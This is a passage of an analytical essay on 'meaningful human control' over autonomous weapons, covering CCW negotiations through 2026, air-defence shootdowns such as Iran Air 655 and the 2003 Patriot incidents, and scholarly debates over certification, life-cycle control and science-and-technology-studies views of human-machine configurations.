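Russia called human control an important way to ensure compliance with the law, but said that states should decide on its forms and methods. A state could then choose a person pressing a button as its form of control. The United States praised the report for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary, and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. Reuters had reported in March, in an article carried by ThePrint, that both were among the countries that opposed new binding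 rules because they considered existing law sufficient.

Two years earlier, in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36 found useful elements in the chair's draft but expected states to weaken it at the session and thought agreement unlikely. States eventually weakened the text but did agree on it.

In September 2025, 42 countries declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still thought the result solid enough to negotiate on. Singapore warned against moving too early, arguing that a binding treaty would hardly be effective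 without the states that can build these weapons.

### The review conference of November 2026

In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, proposed a compromise. States would negotiate for fifteen days in each of the next two years and finish a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had asked for a draft by the end of 2027. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

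*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the conference gave no mandate to negotiate legally binding rules. The conference kept Schialer's timetable of two more years of talks, but not his draft protocol. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument it develops should be binding.

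The group can still define what counts as intervention, because paragraph 25 is a working description that states may revise. They could add a sentence excluding approval given without an informed judgement, which would stop a government from using the engineer's button to escape the rules. However, the group works by consensus, so any government that wants to keep this loophole can block the change.

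## What the record of air defence systems says about operator approval

For decades, armed forces have used air defence systems that find, track and shoot down missiles and aircraft, and that give an operator only seconds to approve or stop an attack. At least 89 countries have them. Diplomats in Geneva have concentrated on newer weapons, but *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) studied these older systems to find out what operator approval amounts to in practice. It concluded that human control has in some situations become "effectively meaningless", and that governments have come to accept this without debating it.

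### Twenty-eight systems and five shootdowns

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are short-range guns and missiles such as Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, like the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, and six are built to stop ballistic missiles. For each system they recorded what the machine can do by itself and how upgrades have changed that. Where they could, they also recorded the time from detecting a target to firing in automatic mode and the number of targets the system handles at once, as rough indicators of how much room the operator has to act. Five of the short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds. Russia's S-400 needs nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

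These figures come from manufacturers' brochures, ministry factsheets, think tanks and the press. They describe what a weapon can do, but a gun that can fire in six seconds may spend most of its service life in manual mode. Bode and Watts acknowledge this and add that rules of engagement are mostly secret and change often. Their case therefore depends heavily on five shootdowns for which inquiries and journalists have described what the crews did.

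They divide human control into three parts: the design of the weapon, the limits on where and when a force uses it, and what people do during an engagement. They consider the last part decisive. An operator has to understand the situation, how the system chooses targets, and where it tends to go wrong. She also has to be able to question the machine's choice, and should be able to abort the attack.

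Bode and Watts use Sharkey's five levels of human control. They argue that when a system works at machine speed, level 3, where a person must approve the machine's target, can become little more than level 4, where the person has a limited time to veto the attack. The two levels still differ when an operator freezes, because a level 3 system does not fire without approval.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

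The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner accurately, and the consoles showed it climbing steadily. But a sailor at one console reported, with growing agitation, that it was descending towards the ship. Another had labelled the airliner an F-14 after picking up a signal that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) puts the time from first detection to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds. Captain Will Rogers heard of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute to make the decision.

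Rogers was watching the gunboats on his large screen and relied on an officer beside him for information about aircraft. That officer could have seen the true altitude on the console directly in front of him, but he passed on the report of a descent without looking. He later explained that he had worked with the people who made the report and "had no reason to doubt them." General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought this last report might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the matter.

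Before the findings came out, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported a leak that blamed the crew, and noted that some in Washington suspected the navy of protecting Aegis. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he assigned the principal responsibility to Iran and found no culpable conduct on the ship. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had one person's administrative censure withdrawn, and the navy disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

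This was a terrible decision, but it was hardly a nominal approval of a machine's proposal, because Aegis did not propose the target. Crowe pointed out that the system could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so it did not identify the aircraft as civilian, as Kahn and colleagues say it did. Rogers had also held his fire at 20 miles, against advice, because he lacked electronic evidence of a fighter. If anyone gave approval without checking, it was the officer beside him, and he was approving a colleague's report rather than a machine's proposal.

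Bode and Watts blame the way the crew and Aegis worked together. Rogers did not know, for example, that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The nearby frigate *Sides* had no Aegis but received the same radar data, and its captain judged that the airliner was not behaving like a fighter. The comparison is suggestive, although Rogers was in the middle of a gunfight.

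### Two airliners over Ukraine and Iran

The evidence on the next two cases is thinner. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile, fired from territory that pro-Russian separatists held in eastern Ukraine, shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and killed 298 people. The crew apparently used the launch vehicle alone, without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. Its screen would have shown a symbol and an altitude but little to distinguish an airliner from a military transport. Nobody has established how long the crew took to fire or how much of the process was automatic. Dutch prosecutors charged four men over obtaining and deploying the Buk.

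On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops hours earlier, and commanders had warned their crews to expect cruise missiles. The operator had a short-range radar, incomplete information on civilian traffic and about ten seconds to decide. He tried to get authorisation but could not get through. The aircraft's speed, its altitude and its place in a civilian corridor all indicated that it was an airliner. Iranian leaders blamed human error, yet the general in charge said that at the highest level of alert "you should just press a button". Bode and Watts base this account mainly on press reports from the days after the crash.

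### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot cases bear most directly on the operator who presses the fire button. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in late March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs 2004) reported that the army kept its investigation of the second shootdown secret, so less is public about that Patriot crew.

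The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the officer who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training. The crew saw the software's classification on a screen, sent the aircraft an identification request, and got no reply. Requiring their approval could therefore have protected a friendly aircraft only if its transponder and the identification system were both working. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that this identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The army also knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but according to Bode and Watts it treated this as a fault for programmers to fix and did not prepare operators for it.

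Operators had learned to trust the software, and the task force explained why that was dangerous in Iraq. The army had designed the procedure for heavy missile attacks, when most of what approaches is hostile. In this war there were nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would then be wrong, but an operator who knew only the one-in-10,000 error rate would have little reason to hesitate.

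Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and said the crew had acted "in accordance with existing procedures", according to the Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British inquiry also cited the software's criteria, the crew's training and the battery's operating on its own. So the operators did not become a moral crumple zone. But if the crew could follow procedure and still accept a wrong classification after one unreliable check, the army's procedure required only nominal approval.

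### Norms that arise from practice

Bode and Watts use "norm" to mean an understanding of what is appropriate that guides how a group behaves. States can create a norm openly, by debating a rule and writing it down, or through practice. For example, engineers design a screen that shows a symbol and a countdown, an army trains its crews to trust it, other countries buy the same system, and each upgrade gives the computer a few more tasks. After thirty years, officers may take it for granted that an operator's role is to decide within six seconds whether to veto the system's choice, though no government ever argued for that.

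Bode discussed the same contrast in a 2023 article on "practice-based" and "public-deliberative" norms and in a May 2025 paper for HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. She and Watts see a danger in the two kinds of norm developing side by side. Diplomats negotiate a standard of human control in public while armed forces settle on a lower one in practice. If a treaty then requires human control without defining it, governments can say that their crews already exercise it.

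The best evidence that human approval can be nominal is an American law. Bode and Watts report that since 1987 it has forbidden missile defence systems to use lethal fire except by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined those words. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that the army meets the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He was describing one army and one kind of weapon, but he knew both well. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also uses the word "appropriate".

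### Whether the accidents support the inference

Bode and Watts chose prominent disasters. When an operator notices an airliner and holds fire, there is usually no inquiry, so we can't tell from the five shootdowns how often operators catch mistakes. In 2003, Patriot crews also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, and none of the missiles hurt anyone in the coalition.

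The accidents are better evidence about working conditions, because the operators' training, their screens and the minute they had to decide were presumably much the same on days when nothing went wrong. But the five cases do not share one fault. The Patriot crew trusted their system when it was wrong, the *Vincennes* crew misreported what their system correctly showed, and the Buk crew apparently lacked equipment that might have helped them recognise an airliner. More time would probably have helped in each case, but so would a clearer altitude display or a link to civilian radar.

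The argument for acting quickly is also unusually strong in air defence. In May 1987 the American frigate *Stark* watched an Iraqi jet for about an hour, and its captain decided not to engage. The jet fired two missiles and killed 37 sailors. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives ship self-defence systems as an example of weapons that can work less well with a human in the loop, and warns that an illusion of control may distract people from better safeguards.

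In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay "within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they work within tight limits, target munitions and allow a person to override them. Horowitz and Scharre had already treated such weapons as examples of accepted practice. On this view, a commander exercises human judgement when switching on Phalanx, knowing that anything flying fast and low at the ship is almost certainly a missile.

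That argument is persuasive for a warship in an empty sea, but much less so for a Patriot battery beneath 41,000 friendly flights or a Tor beside an international airport. All five shootdowns involved aircraft with people on board, flying where friendly or civilian traffic was common. An operator's six seconds matter more when a larger share of what fits the target profile is friendly or civilian.

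It is also unclear whether states consider the operator's small role appropriate or merely tolerate it. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. After 2003, Patriot crews had to get permission from an air force authority before engaging, which Hawley thought made the system useless against ballistic missiles because they arrive too quickly. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control. Armed forces that had simply accepted a nominal operator would not have done this. Bode and Watts reply that the changes were tactical, that Patriot training stayed much the same, and that states went on adding automation. The evidence supports them on these points, but it also shows that armed forces contest the norm of a small operator role after each disaster, so the norm is weaker than a settled one.

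The inference would be much stronger if the same habits spread to weapons that attack targets on the ground. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the British Parliament that he and Bode were preparing a study of loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to strike. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief that cites their work, says that these weapons usually attack with human approval, although some appear able to use force without human intervention. This shows what the weapons might do, but not yet that their operators get only a few seconds to decide.

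Bode and Watts want international law to require their conditions for control. Applied strictly, these would rule out a gun that fires six seconds after detecting a missile, since nobody can properly question the machine's choice in that time. States are very unlikely to give up such guns. They could instead write an exception for defences against incoming munitions, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. Under that exception, a government could not cite its warships' use of these guns since 1980 to justify giving an operator six seconds to approve a strike on a town.

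## The objection that "meaningful" moves the problem without solving it

Suppose a defence ministry learns that Captain Lewis has eight seconds to approve each target. It accepts that this is too short, raises the limit to 30 seconds, and certifies that officers with 30 seconds exercise meaningful human control. If the official who signed the certificate never checked whether 30 seconds was enough, the ministry has added a second nominal approval to the first. The general objection has four steps:

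1. An armed force can satisfy a rule that only requires human approval by employing a nominal approver.
2. If the rule requires meaningful approval, someone has to judge what is meaningful.
3. That judge is usually the state that uses the weapon.
4. The state wants to use the weapon, so its officials may certify their own arrangements without really examining them.

If all this is right, the rubber stamp passes from the operator to the official who certifies her.

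Article 36 itself supplied the first step of the objection. The second step is true but proves little, because someone has to apply every rule. Even if the rule required only human approval, someone would have to decide whether an officer who pressed the button by falling asleep on it had given approval. The third step describes current practice fairly well, since states review their own weapons and need not publish the results.

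The last step is the weakest, because a certifying official may have months to decide, a file of test results and only one question to answer. She is therefore much better placed to exercise judgement than Captain Lewis. She can be tested in the same way as an operator, by asking whether she would have refused the certificate if 30 seconds had been too short. But her mistakes can affect many more approvals. If a colonel orders 300 a night, one careless certificate covers 9,000 in a month.

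### One phrase with several meanings

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) thought states could easily agree on the phrase because they did not have to agree on what it required. She imagined three states that all support it. State X takes it to mean that an informed person approves each action of a weapon. State Y takes it to mean that an operator can watch the weapon and veto what it does, and State Z only that people wrote the program. All three could sign the same treaty, and State Z would not have to change anything. Crootof also cites a report of a view like State Z's. An American delegate reportedly implied in Geneva in 2014 that humans would of course control autonomous weapons, because they are responsible for the programming.

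A list of conditions does not end the disagreement. Crootof expected that if states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's three components, they would start arguing about what "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" mean. They would also have to settle who must exercise the control: the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders the attack, or the soldier who carries it out.

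Pakistan and the United States objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" for opposite reasons. Neslage (2015), in *Does "Meaningful Human Control" Have Potential*, reports that Pakistan, which wanted a clear and complete ban, found the phrase too vague. The United States objected that it left out much of what people do when they develop, buy and use weapons. Austria said in 2014 that weapons without meaningful human control already violated IHL, and a year later that it did not regard the phrase as a new legal norm. Neslage concludes that the phrase is appealingly simple but too vague to work in practice.

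Masoud Zamani reached a similar verdict in a March 2025 article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, arguing that meaningful human control had yet to become a clear and enforceable standard. He traced part of the confusion to Article 36's first paper, in which the group asked Britain both to exercise such control over attacks and to renounce weapons that could attack without it. These requests are compatible, since the first concerns how weapons are used and the second concerns which weapons a state may have. Zamani is more convincing about the states' 2024 list of the elements of control. He points out that judgement "to the extent required by" IHL could refer to the existing rules or to new ones that states have yet to write.

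Although "meaningful" is vague, Crootof thought the extreme cases were clear. A well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does is in control, while the person at the fire button is a rubber stamp and "likely a legal and moral scapegoat". A government would therefore struggle to use that vagueness to defend the button-presser. It could defend an officer with 30 seconds much more easily, because she falls in the wide grey area between the extremes.

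### Certificates that become checklists

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification" as the main safeguard. She considered control in the last moments before a strike largely an illusion. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots were in control, but they had little time, and a controller had not passed on what he knew about the flight. One investigation found 130 human errors.

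In her other example, from May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers missed the error. The crew could do little about the error, so the people who approved the target had the best chance of preventing the strike.

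Cummings would therefore have people certify both the target and the weapon. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target was legitimate and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove that an autonomous weapon could identify and engage such targets better than people could. She wanted international standards for this proof and an end to American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. But she wrote that engineers did not yet know how to test such systems for errors in unforeseen conditions. An official who certified such a weapon anyway would have no good way to check what they were approving.

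Testing can also weaken an operator's judgement while appearing to improve it. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, explains how this could happen without bad intentions. Developers test targeting software with the people who will operate it. Suppose these operators keep rejecting a valid target because it is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't, or because lights are flashing in a corner of the screen. The developers remove the misleading details, and the operators correctly accept more of the software's proposals. Each change is sensible, but after enough of them the developers have built a screen that leads operators to agree with the machine, and Davidovic doubts that those operators still exercise meaningful control.

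A ministry that scores operators on accuracy may come to prefer those who approve every proposal without thinking. Suppose the careful operator approves 95% of valid targets and 30% of wrong ones, and five of the 100 proposals in a trial are wrong. She makes the correct decision about 94 times, while an operator who approves everything is correct 95 times. The careful operator scores higher only if more than one proposal in 15 is wrong. A ministry that wants to avoid this mistake can report separately how many wrong targets each operator stopped.

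Officials may satisfy even a detailed standard on paper without ensuring meaningful control. Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) proposes such a standard, with five elements drawn from official statements and academic papers from 2013 to 2021: awareness, weaponeering (the choice of a suitable weapon and settings), context control, predictability and accountability. An official could mark "awareness" as satisfied because every officer had attended a course. Yet Kwik counts automation bias among the things that undermine awareness, and a training record does not show whether an officer trusts the software too much. Zamani observes that training is evidence of the operator's competence, which does not amount to any particular degree of control over the weapon.

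### Control by designers and planners

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the operator. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when it fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. In her scenario, public discussion then centres on whether the operator had meaningful human control.

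Trabucco calls this the wrong question. A planner had sent the drone into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places, and developers had set the limits of what it could do. Designers can also influence an operator who has plenty of time. She may approve a strike if the screen shows a 95% probability that the target is an enemy, but she might refuse it if the screen emphasised the 5% probability that it is not.

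Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarises Trabucco's later work on this life-cycle view. Designers exercise judgement when they choose the training data and the display. Commanders exercise it when they limit the area, targets and duration of a mission, and when they decide how to train their units and maintain the weapon. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control. If lawyers are absent from design, engineers end up settling legal questions through technical choices. Trabucco therefore wants states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when.

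Others have made similar arguments. *Meaningful human command* proposes speaking of command instead of control, partly to ease the conflict between human control and the benefits of autonomy. Zamani thinks meaningful human control works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test on the battlefield. He compares it to the legal tests for whether a state is responsible for a militia, which were not designed to decide whether a particular person helped commit a crime.

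The life-cycle view is a good guide to where nominal approval comes from. If Captain Lewis has too little time, the likely cause is a decision someone made months earlier. But those decisions cannot replace a judgement about the vehicle on her screen, because the designer and the planner have never seen it. Zamani's framework would also rely heavily on national weapons reviews, which would leave the decision with officials of the state that wants the weapon. Trabucco herself warns against assuming that human control exists somewhere in the process when it may not. Her recommendation would at least make that assumption easier to check, since a ministry would have to name the people who were supposed to make the judgement.

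### Asking for accuracy or legality instead

A human approver may be the wrong thing to ask for. Davidovic argues that if a weapon works better without one, safety is no reason to keep one. She sees no important moral difference between two ways of choosing a target. In one, an operator picks out a man who is approaching a friendly base in enemy territory, wearing an enemy uniform and carrying a rocket launcher. In the other, an operator sets a defence system to engage anyone who fits that description. If the information is equally good, she thinks the choice should depend on which method works better.

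In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) later distinguished five purposes that human control might serve: safety, responsibility, dignity, consent and democratic engagement, and institutional stability. Each may require a person at a different point in the process. For safety, evidence about what works should decide where the person goes, or whether there is one. For responsibility, an arbitrary assignment may be enough if it is clear. On most accounts, respect for a target's dignity requires a human as the last link before the killing. Institutional stability may require only the appearance of control, which can help people trust a system even if it doesn't make the system safer.

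This explains how a government and its critics can disagree so completely about Captain Lewis, who may reassure the public very well but protect it poorly. Davidovic still wants to keep people in some parts of the process. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can control military AI.

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that weapons nobody can guide or stop after launch can already be under meaningful human control. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. Her weapon detects tanks by radar, sound and vibration, but may mistake a bulldozer for one. She therefore keeps it away from building sites, launches it at night when farmers are at home, and sets it to switch itself off after an hour. In Wood's view the weapon extends her will, much as a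 thermostat does when someone sets it to 72 degrees. He thinks control depends on people setting the rules the weapon follows, not on their approving each shot. He considers the demand for direct control over individual attacks a ban in disguise, which would also prohibit missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

Wood criticises people who approve whatever a machine proposes more harshly than Article 36 does. He thinks decision-support systems often lead officers to hand over their judgement, and that officers who do so control nothing, even if they make every final decision. A carefully launched autonomous weapon could therefore be under more human control than Captain Lewis's strikes. That seems right for a single grid square at night, which a soldier can study in advance.

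Wood's argument is less helpful when nobody knows whether the soldier studied the square. He assumes that states act in good faith, because he thinks rules would not matter otherwise. But a ministry may sincerely believe that 30 seconds is enough because it badly needs the strikes. The law requires many companies to hire auditors even though most companies keep honest accounts. Wood also says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the weapon and merely uses it negligently. Control in this sense does not show that anyone has judged an attack.

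Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, distinguishes between "meaningful" control that is effective and "meaningful" control that a responsible person exercises in a morally acceptable way. The person firing into the air has only the first kind of control. Miller also argues that a program cannot apply a moral principle itself, only a substitute, such as a rule to shoot armed people in a certain colour of uniform when nobody else is near. The substitute reflects the judgement of the few people who chose it. He would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop but accept some supervised ones under strict conditions.

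Replacing human approval with an accuracy test also requires someone to decide which targets were correct, where to run the test and how many errors to accept. The officers who described Lavender said it was correct in 90% of cases, but this figure depends on how the staff who checked the sample defined a militant. If the armed force sets the definition and keeps the results, its claims about accuracy deserve as much suspicion as its claims about human control.

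### Testing the 30-second certificate

The ministry has to say what 30 seconds is enough time to do. In earlier work, Crootof called a weapon "effectively autonomous" if its operator lacks the time to evaluate the target, its military significance and the likely incidental effects. Thirty seconds allows ten seconds for each of these. At that rate, one officer can also review 300 targets in two and a half hours, or 960 in an eight-hour shift, which may be why the ministry chose 30 seconds.

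Suppose the ministry ran a trial with 20 wrong targets hidden among the valid ones. The officers stopped 18, so the ministry reports that they catch 90% of errors. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. If 30 of the 300 proposals on an average night are wrong, officers would miss three at the reported rate but nine or ten at 68%.

The trial may also have been too easy. The officers were rested and knew they were being tested. Perhaps all 20 wrong targets were tractors and buses, and none was a real rocket launcher beside an occupied house. The ministry should also have run the trial with eight seconds and with five minutes. If officers stop 18 of 20 wrong targets with 30 seconds and all 20 with five minutes, the ministry has to justify accepting the two misses. Without this comparison, it has no evidence that 30 seconds is better than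 any other time limit.

Several people might want to contest the certificate, but each would have difficulty doing so:

| Who objects | What they might know | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Captain Lewis | That she often needs longer | She sees only her own cases, and her superiors control her career |
| The ministry's weapons reviewer | How the trial worked | She works for the ministry and may have no duty to review software that only proposes targets |
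| A member of parliament | What the ministry promised | The trial results are probably secret |
| A criminal court | What happened in one strike | It judges a person's guilt, not the 30-second rule |
| Another government | How long its own officers need | It cannot usually compel the ministry to answer |
| A victim's family or a journalist | That the missile hit a school bus | They do not know what was on the officer's screen |

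*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that IHL binds states but has no binding forum. This is slightly too strong, since the International Court of Justice can hear such disputes, but generally only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Criminal courts are a poor substitute because, according to Crootof, they can convict someone of a serious violation of IHL only if that person acted wilfully, and everyone involved with an autonomous weapon may have acted carefully. She has proposed a system of "war torts", which would make states liable for serious violations and compensate the victims. The family of someone killed on the school bus could then bring a claim without proving that Captain Lewis or the official who certified her committed a crime.

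At present, outsiders depend heavily on people who are willing to talk, such as the officers who described the 20-second checks in Gaza.

The series of judges, each checking the one before, can stop at someone who does not want the strikes and can see the evidence. For example, a government could give an independent inspector the trial data and the approval logs, and let her find out what the missiles hit and insert wrong targets into exercises without warning. She might still make mistakes, but she would have no stake in finding that 30 seconds was enough.

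A treaty could instead take the decision away from the ministry by setting a minimum time, such as two minutes per target. But an officer could comply by waiting two minutes without assessing the target, and a ship's crew would have to break the rule whenever a missile approached.

### Whether the replies answer the objection

Article 36 replies that it left the phrase open on purpose, as what Roff and Moyes call "a space for discussion and negotiation". This answers the complaint about vagueness, because States X, Y and Z now have to explain their different readings to one another. It was a better answer in 2016 than it is now. Negotiators who decide by consensus may never agree on what the phrase means, and the ministry can go on using its certificate while they talk.

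Crootof also thought vagueness could be useful. She noted that states agreed everyone has a right to life, although they disagree about abortion and capital punishment. But she wanted existing IHL to set a minimum standard for any interpretation of meaningful human control. She worried mainly about definitions that were too strict. If a precision-guided missile would endanger fewer people than a piloted bomber, a rule that forced a commander to use the bomber would undermine the law it was meant to strengthen.

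This is a good reply to Davidovic and Wood, because it prevents a demand for human control from overriding the protection of civilians. It also limits what a ministry can do by certification. If an officer has no reason to hurry and could easily check a house for another ten minutes, the duty to take feasible precautions requires her to do so, whatever the certificate allows. But this duty does not change who decides what was feasible. In most cases the armed force will decide first, and often nobody else will review its decision.

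Heather Roff's reply concerns the claim that the life-cycle view moves control from operators to designers and planners. In *Magnifying human confusion*, which the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL) published in 2024, she wrote that people had misunderstood meaningful human control, a concept she helped to develop. She argued that it had always referred to processes and rules that humans create and govern, and never to physical control of a weapon. If she is right, the life-cycle view does not move control, because operators were never the only people who had it.

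Her account fits the 2016 paper she wrote with Moyes, which covers design and training as well as the attack. It fits Article 36's other papers less well. The 2013 list, which Roff quotes, required a positive action by a human operator, and Article 36 insisted in *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016) on control at the most basic tactical level, not just at higher ones. The two positions can be reconciled, because a positive action is not the same as physical control throughout an attack. But Roff's reply does little to guard against a careless certificate, since the ministry writes the processes and rules. She acknowledged that the hard question is how far people may delegate their authority. She also reported that Moyes had privately called meaningful human control a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate, and complained that the years of debate since then had produced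 little clarity.

The remaining reply is that many vague legal terms work in practice. IHL forbids "excessive" harm to civilians, and courts in many countries expect drivers to take "reasonable" care. Crootof compares meaningful human control to the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering, which are clear in extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. She expected states to work out what "meaningful" requires in the same way, partly by applying it in their weapons reviews.

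This shows that a vague word can still have meaning, but military decisions get less of the outside review that clarifies what "reasonable" means for drivers. A court, rather than the driver, decides whether her driving was reasonable. It hears both sides, examines the evidence and publishes its reasons, so the next driver has a better idea of what the word requires. Courts seldom decide whether an attack was excessive, and states can keep their weapons reviews secret.

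One of Crootof's own examples is not very encouraging either. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate, and the United States replied that self-deactivating mines were not indiscriminate. Most states eventually bypassed this argument by banning anti-personnel mines by name in the 1997 treaty. Practice can also give a word a meaning its supporters never wanted, as Bode and Watts fear is happening with air defence. If nobody successfully challenges the ministry for ten years, its officers may come to take "meaningful" to mean 30 seconds.

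## Science and technology studies on people and machines in targeting

Most proposals for human control assume that the software finds a target and Captain Lewis judges it, whether she has eight seconds for each target or half an hour. In science and technology studies (STS), sociologists, anthropologists and historians investigate how people make and use technology, often by watching them at work. They look especially for the labour and choices that people stop noticing once a technology is running.

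These scholars' central claim about weapons is that agency belongs to a human-machine configuration, the particular arrangement of people, devices, data and procedures that produces a decision. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman defines agency in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* as the capacity for action. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she illustrates the idea with Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia. As a patient loses consciousness, staff, machines and routines gradually take over the work of keeping her alive, and they hand it back as she wakes. Asking only whether the anaesthetist controlled the machines would not explain her survival. On this view, asking whether "the human" controls "the machine" misdescribes a strike, because what Captain Lewis can notice, doubt and refuse depends on the arrangement around her.

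### Rules that somebody has to interpret

Suchman spent twenty years at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she did the study for her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) calls the published version a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of AI. Suchman watched people struggle with a photocopier whose help program could detect little beyond the buttons they pressed. AI researchers at the time treated a plan as instructions that determine what a person does. Suchman argued that people respond to the situation they find, and that plans derive from this activity. A patrol with orders to search every house in a street still has to decide what to do about a locked door or a funeral.

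Suchman applied this idea to the law of war in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, at the April 2016 Geneva meeting for which Article 36 wrote its four elements. She argued that a rule such as distinction relies on people who can relate it to the situation in front of them, a skill that no rule can fully specify. She called this the "strategic vagueness" of rules and thought it made them useful. But designers must specify exactly when a machine should act, and the law gives them no definition of a civilian that they could program. Additional Protocol I essentially says only that a civilian is someone who is not a combatant. Tests can establish that software follows its specification, but not that the specification fits a battlefield where the enemy is trying to defeat it. Suchman concluded that weapons that select human targets by themselves break the law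 and that states should prohibit them.

Suchman's view of machines has held up less well than her view of people. In 2016 she saw no evidence of progress in giving machines the required situational awareness, and her chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) repeats her position that the problem is unsolvable. Current AI models can interpret vague instructions and unfamiliar scenes without a separate rule for each case, so it is now hard to maintain that the problem is unsolvable in principle. Suchman replies that learning programs still depend on the available datasets, which remains a serious worry in a war that produces few reliable ones. Her account of people holds whether or not machines can gain this awareness. If applying the law means judging a situation, an officer who sees only the software's summary of it has very little information with which to do so.

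### What makes a weapon autonomous

Suchman developed the point about configurations with Jutta Weber, another STS scholar, in *Human–machine autonomies* (Suchman and Weber, 2016). They set out to strengthen the case against automated weapons by changing its unit of analysis. They trace ideas of autonomy from early cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, to modern robotics. They object to treating automation as an inevitable advance that the rest of us can only observe, because it results from what people do, and other people can intervene. As Suchman later summarised their argument, anyone asking about autonomy or responsibility has to examine the whole weapon system, including its people, rather than a single person or device.

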